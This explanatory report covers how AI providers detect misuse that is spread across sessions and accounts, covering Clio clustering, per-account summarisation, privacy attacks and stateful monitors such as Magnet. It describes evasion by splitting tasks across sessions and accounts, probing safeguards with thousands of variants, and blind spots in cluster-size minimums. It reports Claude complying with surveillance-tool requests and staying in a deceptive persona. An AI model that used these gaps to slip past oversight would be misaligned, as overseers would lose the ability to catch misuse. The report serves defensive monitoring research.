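# What is lost when no one can observe aggregate usage of a model

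## Who can see how a model is used

Companies that offer AI language models check for misuse such as fraud, hacking and weapons work, but most of their automated checks look at one conversation at a time. Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many conversations or accounts. Whether anyone can do this depends on where the model runs and who keeps the records. A provider, which runs a model on machines it controls and sells or gives access to it, can compare conversations and accounts as long as it keeps the data. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot see how the model is used on other people's machines.

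A dating-app network from April 2026 is an example of misuse on this scale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked with them and about 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 messages per person. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three personas, to reassure suspicious users by taking video calls. Users paid in-app coins to keep talking.

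The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The business was a fraud because of its advertising, its payment scheme and the thousands of personas under one operator, and Anthropic writes that none of this was visible "from inside any exchange". Claude's reasoning did register harm in a few sampled exchanges, for instance where a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in persona. Even these exchanges did not reveal the operation behind the harm. Anthropic's view was partial too, since the studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for the hired workers and to make profile images.

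### Sessions, accounts and monitors

A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, taking actions such as running code or sending email. The model does not carry context from one session to the next. An account is the registration through which a provider grants access and charges for it, and it does not reliably correspond to one person. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A Russia-based group that developed drone software held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. To group the sessions or accounts of one operator, an investigator needs a linking signal, which is anything that connects them, such as a user ID, a payment method or a network address.

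A standard monitor is a classifier that assesses each request or session separately. A stateful monitor stores evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it to assess new ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, call standard monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that an attacker has spread over many accounts. Even a better classifier would miss the evidence in the other transcripts if it were given only one.

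Researchers score monitors mainly on recall, the share of misuse that a monitor catches, and on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Because misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate creates a lot of review work. In a hypothetical service with a million sessions, 100 of them misuse, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 of the 100. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

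This is why Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, cap the false-positive rate and then measure how much misuse a monitor catches under that cap. They reject F1, a common score that combines the share of misuse caught with the share of flags that are correct, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases, which is far higher in a test set than in real traffic. Their 10% cap is workable for a benchmark, but at the invented service it would allow 100,000 false alarms.

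Readers comparing published figures also need to check the units. Brown and colleagues count a whole attack campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, but they count false positives per conversation.

### Misuse that needs an aggregate view

Task decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In Pramod and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker with a harmful goal *h* writes requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together suffice for *h*, though no single request does. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtain remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

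If all the parts of a task arrive in one session, a monitor that reads the whole session can still put them together. This is harder when the parts are spread across sessions, and *Magnet* (2026) names "statelessness across sessions" as the key failure in current detection. Anthropic's report describes a weapons-engineering group in northern Yemen that divided its work on guidance software so that no single session revealed the full purpose. It also describes an Iranian operator building surveillance malware who was refused on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, then had more success after breaking the work into smaller, later sessions.

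Repeated probing of safeguards also looks minor to a provider that sees only one refused request, which shows only that somebody asked and the safeguard held. Hundreds of slight variations on that request amount to a search for wording that gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this among the attacks that become visible only across multiple requests. In a case from the threat report, an AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to make it reveal its reasoning. The large majority failed, and the lab then built a bigger campaign on those that had worked.

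Some operators coordinate several accounts. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it traced to two linked units associated with Iranian security agencies. One unit worked on a web front end and social-network analysis, the other on tools for collecting identities, and both fed the same central surveillance system. A reviewer who looked at only one of these accounts might have seen just a programmer's project, and Claude did comply with many of the requests for surveillance tools.

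Much of the harm in bulk deception and bulk extraction comes from their volume. The dating network is an example of bulk deception. The main form of bulk extraction is illicit distillation, the unauthorised collection of one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Its requests carried a fixed added instruction, so a single exchange looked somewhat suspicious, but an observer needed the count to tell an industrial campaign from one curious user.

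### Five arrangements

The same request can leave very different records depending on how the user reaches the model. In the table, a host is a company that runs an open-weight model for customers, whether or not it developed the model. Self-hosting means that users run such a model themselves, on hardware they own or rent. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request.

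| Arrangement | Who can see content | Who can see account data | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider, for as long as it keeps logs | The provider | The provider |
| Same model through a cloud company | The cloud company, the developer or both, depending on the cloud and the model | The cloud company; also the developer where it operates the model | The cloud company; also the developer where it operates the model |
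| ZDR | Automated checks during processing; afterwards nobody at the provider, with narrow exceptions | The provider or cloud company | The provider or cloud company |
| Open-weight model at a host | The host, if it keeps logs; the developer only if it is the host | The host | The host, for its own service only |
| Self-hosting | The user | Nobody for the model; a company that rents out the hardware knows its customer | Nobody for the model; a company that rents out the hardware can end the rental |

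A provider that can see how its model is used may still restrict which conversations its staff can read. Under Anthropic's rules, no employee can by default read the conversations it retains from its most capable models, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in controlled cases, for example after an automated system has flagged something. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the customer's content from those logs. OpenAI's documentation defines account, usage and billing data separately from content, so a provider under ZDR still knows who its customer is and how much that customer uses.

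The cloud arrangement is the untidy one. Claude Fable 5 is available through three large clouds, and what Anthropic can see differs on each:

- On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them.
- On Google's cloud, customers must agree to share the retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.
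- On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic operates the model itself, while customers pay through Microsoft's marketplace, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, looks for patterns of abuse and can suspend a customer. It states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. If an operator opened accounts on several clouds, each company would therefore hold only part of the evidence.

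Often a business sits between the provider and the person typing, because it has built an app on the provider's model. The business can keep its own users' conversations, but to the provider it may look like one large customer. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, which is sensible when the business is honest, but in the dating case the business itself was the offender.

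OpenAI and Anthropic are both developing compromises for customers who want zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic is introducing an option to hold monitoring data in storage that the customer controls.

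When a cloud host runs an open-weight model, the model's developer can't see how it is used. The cloud company DigitalOcean tells its customers that it never sends their data back to the model's creator. The host may not monitor usage closely either. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists a rule that Amazon stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, but it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A host can close an account, but the customer can take the same model to another host or download it.

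When users host a model themselves, no outside host can see how it is used either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally hosted models as "less monitorable or not monitorable", whereas a company that serves a model remotely can authenticate users, limit their rate of use and block them at any time. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

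### Detection, attribution and prevalence

An aggregate view can supply three things, and an observer may well get one without the others. One is detection, which means noticing that an operation exists. Detection depends heavily on content and doesn't require knowing who is responsible. Anthropic found and banned an account that someone in China was using to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, but could not attribute the work to a specific entity.

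Attribution ties the activity to an operator, and without it a provider may keep banning the same people. After Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it connects to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious reseller traffic to a particular organisation instead of banning accounts individually. In the dating case, that meant removing many throwaway organisations along with the accounts of the studio's employees. Attribution relies mostly on signals that link accounts, and many of these are in account data. A provider under ZDR could still notice that two customers pay with the same card, but it would have trouble telling what either had done.

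Measuring how common a misuse is requires a count over a known period and a known body of traffic, which case studies cannot provide. Anthropic says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them for being notable or new. The closest thing to a count in the report is a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. The sweep found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. The count is useful because it includes ordinary work alongside the alarming cases, but it is probably an undercount even for Anthropic's own service, since it would miss any researcher who hid their affiliation well enough. Nobody can run such a sweep for self-hosted models.

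## Finding patterns by summarising and grouping conversations

A provider that keeps its logs still has to find the patterns in them. Its staff cannot read millions of messages a day, and a standard monitor mostly catches the kinds of harm that its designers thought to list. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this problem (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. The system uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic and shows analysts a description of each group.

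Clio works offline on a batch of past conversations. The batches in the 2024 paper were random samples covering one to three weeks. It can therefore reveal an operation but, unlike newer monitors that cluster traffic in real time, cannot block a request as it arrives.

### How Clio works

The version that Anthropic uses for research has six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its answer to an open question is at most two sentences long, and the prompt tells it to leave out names, other proper nouns and anything else that identifies a person. The gist of the request survives, but the user's wording and most of the detail do not.
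2. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, placing summaries with similar meanings close together. Two requests can match even if they have no words in common.
3. An algorithm called *k*-means sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It looks for *k* centre points that make the total squared distance from each summary to its nearest centre as small as possible. Each conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it covered several topics.
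4. A larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Research analysts see only these descriptions and some counts.
5. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. Claude then rates the remaining descriptions for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.
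6. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, level by level, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen themes and work down to thousands of specific ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the first step.

Safety work uses a different version of Clio. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff can link the results of safety runs to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people may see those results. These runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy rating because they are meant to find accounts that break the rules. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers can open the conversations in it. Neither version covers organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

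### How well the clusters match the conversations

Human raters compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones covered long conversations on several topics and left out some requests. Claude tended to keep the more harmful requests, so these omissions matter less if the aim is to find misuse. Raters also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

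Tamkin and colleagues then tested the system from end to end on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness when writing and summarising the test conversations. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped.

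These are good results for sorting traffic into broad topics, but weak evidence that Clio would find a small operation, because the harmful topics in the test averaged more than a thousand conversations each. The accuracy figures also apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out that nobody had validated questions about, say, the user's mood or Claude's conduct.

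According to the appendix, Anthropic prompts Claude to prefer cluster titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a cluster can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Ordinary legal guidance might be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Clio is still useful for noticing that a pattern exists, but Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common a harm is by counting with fixed categories instead of using the clusters.

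### What the safety runs found

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, describes a large cluster of conversations that Clio found in late September 2024, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators looked into the accounts, concluded that they formed an automated network producing spam, and removed them.

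Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one such violation, but it banned these for coordinating. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts and led Anthropic to remove resellers. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a simple search for matching text would have missed several of these operations, but Clio grouped them because their requests had similar meanings.

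Anthropic also ran Clio when it did not know what to look for. After it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop in October 2024, analysts clustered a large sample of the conversations that used this ability. Before the US elections that November, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further runs, some manual review and account removals. The removals were mostly for ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

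The third use was to find errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers. Claude rated each conversation in a sample of 500,000 from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were more useful:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal information. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
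- They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60% of conversations.

This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. In a check on 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is high enough to use them for deciding where to look but not for judging individual cases.

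Anthropic later credited Clio, among other techniques, with helping it investigate the cases in its April 2025 misuse report. This evidence shows that clustering can find coordinated misuse that a standard monitor would miss, but it gives no estimate of recall, because nobody knows how many networks Clio missed. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent.

### Small clusters and small operations

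A minimum cluster size protects people because a description of 500 users' conversations reveals little about any one of them. It also hides anything that only a few accounts do. If the minimum were 25 accounts, the 16 accounts that Anthropic traced to Iranian security agencies would not appear in the results, even if Clio had grouped them perfectly. The distillation campaign could still appear because it had more than 3,500 accounts.

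*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives an idea of how much identifying information a minimum cluster size removes. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the summaries quoted from the conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. The leaks stopped when Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and blanked out text that looked like an identifier. This is unsurprising, since the filter included patterns for the planted strings. The experiment also differs from Clio, which does not quote from conversations.

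Requiring a minimum cluster size cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, but the removed clusters had held only about 7% of the planted strings. If the strings were spread fairly evenly, this defence removes two-fifths of the separate topics while barely changing the picture of what most people do.

Anthropic resolves the conflict by dropping the minimum in safety runs, but a small operation can still disappear in three other ways. Suppose an operator holds 500 conversations and a run samples one conversation in every hundred:

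- About five of the operator's conversations will be in the sample.
- If the average cluster holds 100 conversations, those five will probably share a cluster with other people's.
- The model that writes the description reads 50 of the 100 summaries, so it will see two or three of the five, and its instructions are to describe what most of the summaries have in common.

The numbers here are invented, except for the 50 summaries and the average cluster size, which comes from the paper's cost estimate. Anthropic keeps its real values of *k* secret because they could reveal "the volume at which coordinated behavior would likely not be caught". An analyst can improve the odds by first narrowing the sample, as Anthropic did for the elections, but that requires some idea of what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse.

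Task decomposition is a problem for a different reason. Clio groups similar conversations, but the parts of a divided task may not resemble each other. If an operator asks for a web front end in one session and a tool for collecting identities in another, the two requests will probably be placed in different clusters, each among similar requests from honest programmers.

The minimum also limits what people outside the company can check. In a pilot that Anthropic reported in August 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will better protect users'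 privacy but make outside researchers even less likely to notice a small operation that Anthropic has missed.

### Summarising one account at a time

Another way to combine conversations is by user. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described how Anthropic monitored the feature that let Claude operate a computer. Their main example is a request to click a button on a website. That request alone doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

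The system works in two stages. First, a model summarises each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens (units of text) and many screenshots, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then read them together, usually all from one user, and report on the overall pattern of use. The report assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person should review it, and cites particular interactions so that the reviewer can check its claims.

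Human raters found 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. For the second stage, reviewers read the report, then the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable" but give no figures for their precision or recall. This is a significant gap because the second stage is meant to catch what a standard monitor misses.

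In use, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not list that harm. Excluding activity by Anthropic's known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The feature was a few months old, so this is weak evidence of what misuse a more capable agent would attract.

Clio depends on conversations being alike, so it can miss a task divided into dissimilar parts. Summarising by account can connect those parts if they all come from the same account. If an operator spreads them over several accounts, this method fails unless the provider has a signal that links the accounts and lets it summarise them together. Clio does not need such a signal, but an operation that uses many accounts for varied, ordinary-looking work could escape both methods.

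### Can the published clusters leak?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations. A Claude-based auditor judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. After Clio's first step, this fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below on the five-point scale. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, where the private details were fake ones the researchers had inserted.

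That test measured accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew a few facts about the target, planted conversations in the data and read the resulting cluster descriptions. In a dataset of about 1,000 conversations, with Clio running on Claude models, the attacker correctly named the target's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

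Clio's privacy auditor did badly when the researchers gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score.

The attack became much harder as the dataset grew. At 100,000 conversations, with an attacker who knew five of the target's symptoms, it extracted the illness from only 2% of the targets, though every answer it gave was correct. The low rate is reassuring for most users, but a company that promises privacy to all of them still fails if the attack exposes a few.

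Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but would take far more effort than the reward justifies. An outsider would not know the sampling period or research question in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked up by random sampling and get past human review. Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic wants larger minimums for clusters.

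Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot has created new insiders, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design. They add that malicious users already send traffic in bulk, and Anthropic's account of a campaign making nearly 3 million exchanges a day supports this. The Imperial team worked from finished clusters, so its result does not show whether planted conversations are a practical threat.

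Other companies have built similar systems with different trade-offs. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft's system for health conversations resembles Clio, while OpenAI's assigns conversations to fixed labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels make personal details less likely to appear in the results, but they can't be used to identify a kind of misuse that nobody put on the list. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a Clio-like system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can change the published result, but its stricter settings lost most of the topics.

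### The surveillance objection

A system that reads conversations in bulk and sorts people's requests by topic could serve a censor as well as a safety team. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse such a system to undermine civil liberties, that users may find it invasive, and that a cluster could expose a community even if it identified no individual. The civil society groups they consulted also asked about government access to the data.

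In response, Anthropic points to limits on Clio, which collects summaries where it can, does not support analysis by location, and restricts who may see sensitive results. Anthropic also does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. It argues that clustering techniques were already widely available, and that disclosing its system was better than running it in secret. Clio can also reduce intrusion, since it exposed classifiers that were flagging innocent people and lets reviewers start from suspicious patterns instead of reading conversations at random.

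The reply is stronger for the research version, where minimum group sizes and privacy ratings limit what any analyst can learn. Safety runs omit both, so users depend on Anthropic's access rules and the judgement of the few people allowed to see the results. The Imperial audit doesn't cover this risk, because its threat model explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system.

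## Monitors that gather evidence across sessions and accounts

Clio only looks at past conversations. To stop a divided task before the user has the last part, a provider needs a stateful monitor that runs as requests arrive. Some cover a single long conversation, some cover everything one user does, and some compare accounts that appear unrelated. A monitor with wider coverage can catch a task that an operator has spread across more conversations or accounts, but it also has more harmless traffic to search and more chances to mistake that traffic for misuse.

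The standard monitors that a cross-session monitor has to beat are improving. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The classifier reduced the service's output speed by only 0.6%. But it judges one session at a time, and standard monitors catch less misuse when a task is split across sessions because each part contains less evidence of harm.

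### Tasks divided within one conversation

When all the parts of an attack arrive in one conversation, a sequential monitor can reread the conversation after each new message and judge the requests together. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 4,634 tasks, each with a version divided into harmless-looking parts. Their monitor, a small language model with a carefully written prompt, stopped 93% of the attacks. It outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at 90% lower cost and 50% lower latency, and it remained effective when the researchers scattered many unrelated requests through the conversation.

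Pramod and colleagues got similar results with a sequential monitor on synthetic conversations. With false positives capped at 10%, it caught 95.6% of the divided tasks, while a monitor that saw only the current message caught 78.4%. Rereading the conversation therefore removed about four-fifths of the misses.

The timing of the flags was much worse. For each harmful conversation, Pramod and colleagues marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The sequential monitor's first flag fell inside that window in only 17% of harmful conversations, and nearly all the others came too early. Much of this comes from the scoring, which counts a flag on the user's message as early even if the agent's harmful reply comes next. A version that judged only the agent's actions reached 43%.

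An early refusal stops the attack, but it may also mean that the monitor is reacting to the topic and not to anything the agent has done. Another test supports this suspicion. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. These errors do more harm once a monitor stores its judgements and uses them against later requests.

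### One user, many sessions

If a user opens a new session for each part of a task, the monitor needs a history of that user. The history soon becomes too long to reread at every request, so the designer has to decide what to keep.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025; first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) starts with the simplest option, a monitor that keeps only the user's most recent queries. This worked when about half of the queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries outnumbered harmful ones, because newer queries pushed out the older evidence.

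The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's queries with the highest suspicion scores, however old the queries were, and asked a model to judge the user from those. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a stronger model seems to benefit more from the same history. Each user in this test was a random sample of 10 to 400 queries. False positives still rose considerably when only a small share of a harmful user's queries were harmful.

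Keeping everything is not a solution either, even when it fits into a model's context window. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three different views of the same traffic. It saw each session separately, or the full log in order, or only the 50 messages that a ranking algorithm had picked as most informative. On the harder of two test sets, in which fewer sessions looked suspicious by themselves, the results were:

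| What the judge saw | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on difficult harmless cases, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 | 9 |
| The full log | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 selected messages | 19 | 3 |

In six attacks, the judge flagged a session shown on its own but did not flag the full log. Azarafrooz attributes this to a long series of sessions resembling authorised work, which outweighed the few suspicious ones. Even the longer logs filled only about a tenth of the context window, so length was not the obstacle. The test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models, which is too few to show how much selection helps. But Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result by Hills and colleagues. When an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions, showing monitors more history did not help, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

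### Magnet's checklist

Any method that keeps only the most suspicious messages must judge each message when it arrives. If a user splits a task into parts, one part may look ordinary until the user obtains the others weeks later. In *Magnet*, Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman avoid this problem by recording what the user has obtained instead of how suspicious each message looked.

Experts first list the components of each category of attack. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, without the user's messages, and records which components they contain in a binary vector, with a one for each component present and a zero for each one absent. The monitor combines a user's vectors with a bitwise OR, which gives a one for every component that appeared in at least one session. It flags the user when the combined vector covers a set fraction of the components in any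 category.

If a user's sessions have the vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the user's inventory is *V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ. For a category that requires the set of components *R*, the monitor flags the user when |*V* ∩ *R*| / |*R*| ≥ θ, the chosen fraction.

Take an invented list of six components, in which category X requires A, B, C and D, and category Y requires E and F. A user then has five sessions:

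| Session | A | B | C | D | E | F | Share of X so far | Share of Y so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The inventory after session 5 is 101110. If θ is 75%, the monitor then flags the user for category X, although component B has never appeared. If θ is 50%, it flags the user for category X after session 3. After session 4, the user would also meet the 50% threshold for category Y with only one component, so categories with few components need a higher threshold or more careful definitions.

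The method's main advantage is that harmless sessions and duplicates do not obscure the evidence, so session 2 and the repeat of component A changed nothing. Because the model reads only outputs, an invented innocent reason for a request does not affect the result, and neither does a request that the assistant refused. A reviewer also gets a specific claim to check, such as "three of the four components of X".

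An inventory that never shrinks also fills up for honest users. A web developer could accumulate several components over a year of ordinary work. A provider could let old entries expire, but would then miss an operator who gathers components slowly.

### How much Magnet adds

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, which they adapted from Azarafrooz's work, kept only the 20 messages in a user's history that were closest in meaning to the attack categories. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. The counts below and Magnet's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, are based on that split.

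| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless histories flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

The gain from looking across sessions is large. Magnet and the compressed history each catch at least 46 attacks that the per-session detector misses, with three or four more false alarms. Magnet catches only five more attacks than the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance.

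The researchers' case for Magnet over compression therefore depends more on a second test, in which they filled the history with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up most of its 20 places. Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 5 to 15 copies, the compression detector did about as well as Magnet or better. Removing duplicates before filling the 20 places would probably fix much of the problem.

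This test also indicates how noisy the measurements are. Repetition cannot change the result of an OR, yet Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73% as the number of copies changed. That variation must come from the sampling of attacks or from the model that fills in the vectors, and it is several times larger than Magnet's three-point lead in the main comparison.

When Isak and Dressman mixed harmless sessions into the attack histories, all the detectors kept roughly the same F1. That is reassuring about dilution, but the worry about honest users with long histories would need a separate test.

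The work also covers only two types of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. The expert-written list can only catch attacks that somebody has already broken down into components. The attacks in the test also came from expert-written breakdowns, which probably made them easier to catch than unfamiliar ones. Magnet follows a single user ID, so an operator who uses a different account for each part of an attack would leave several nearly empty inventories. Isak and Dressman suggest combining inventories by payment method, device or network address, but did not test this.

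### Many accounts at once

The online stateful monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built in 2026 needs neither a stable user ID nor a list of components. It looks for requests from different accounts that are related in meaning and slightly suspicious, and it does so quickly enough to refuse a request before the model answers. For each new request, it takes these steps:

1. A standard monitor scores the request and its context for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
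2. An embedding model computes an embedding, *e*, of the same text.
3. The monitor compares *e* with the centre of every existing cluster and picks the closest. If none is close enough, it opens a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the text and its score in a buffer, which drops duplicates and keeps the most suspicious entries at the top.
5. If the new request is fairly suspicious itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the top entries and decides whether to refuse it.

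In step 3, the monitor takes the dot product of *e* with each existing cluster's centre, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, to measure how similar the request is to that centre. If the largest product, *e* · *c*ⱼ, is below a threshold τ, the request starts a new cluster with *e* as its centre. Otherwise the monitor adds the request to cluster *j* and adjusts that cluster's centre slightly. It also merges clusters that keep matching the same requests.

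In step 5, the sum of the *k* highest scores in the cluster must exceed a threshold, and at least *k* entries must each be somewhat suspicious. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The final judge has instructions to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one.

### Why the cost depends on clusters

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

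*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

The first term is the compute used by the standard monitor, which does not depend on how much traffic came before. In the second, *d* is the length of the embedding and *M* is the number of clusters, so *dM* is for comparing the embedding with the cluster centres and *M* log *M* is for sorting them by similarity. In the third, *C* is the compute used by the final judge, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to the judge and 0 otherwise.

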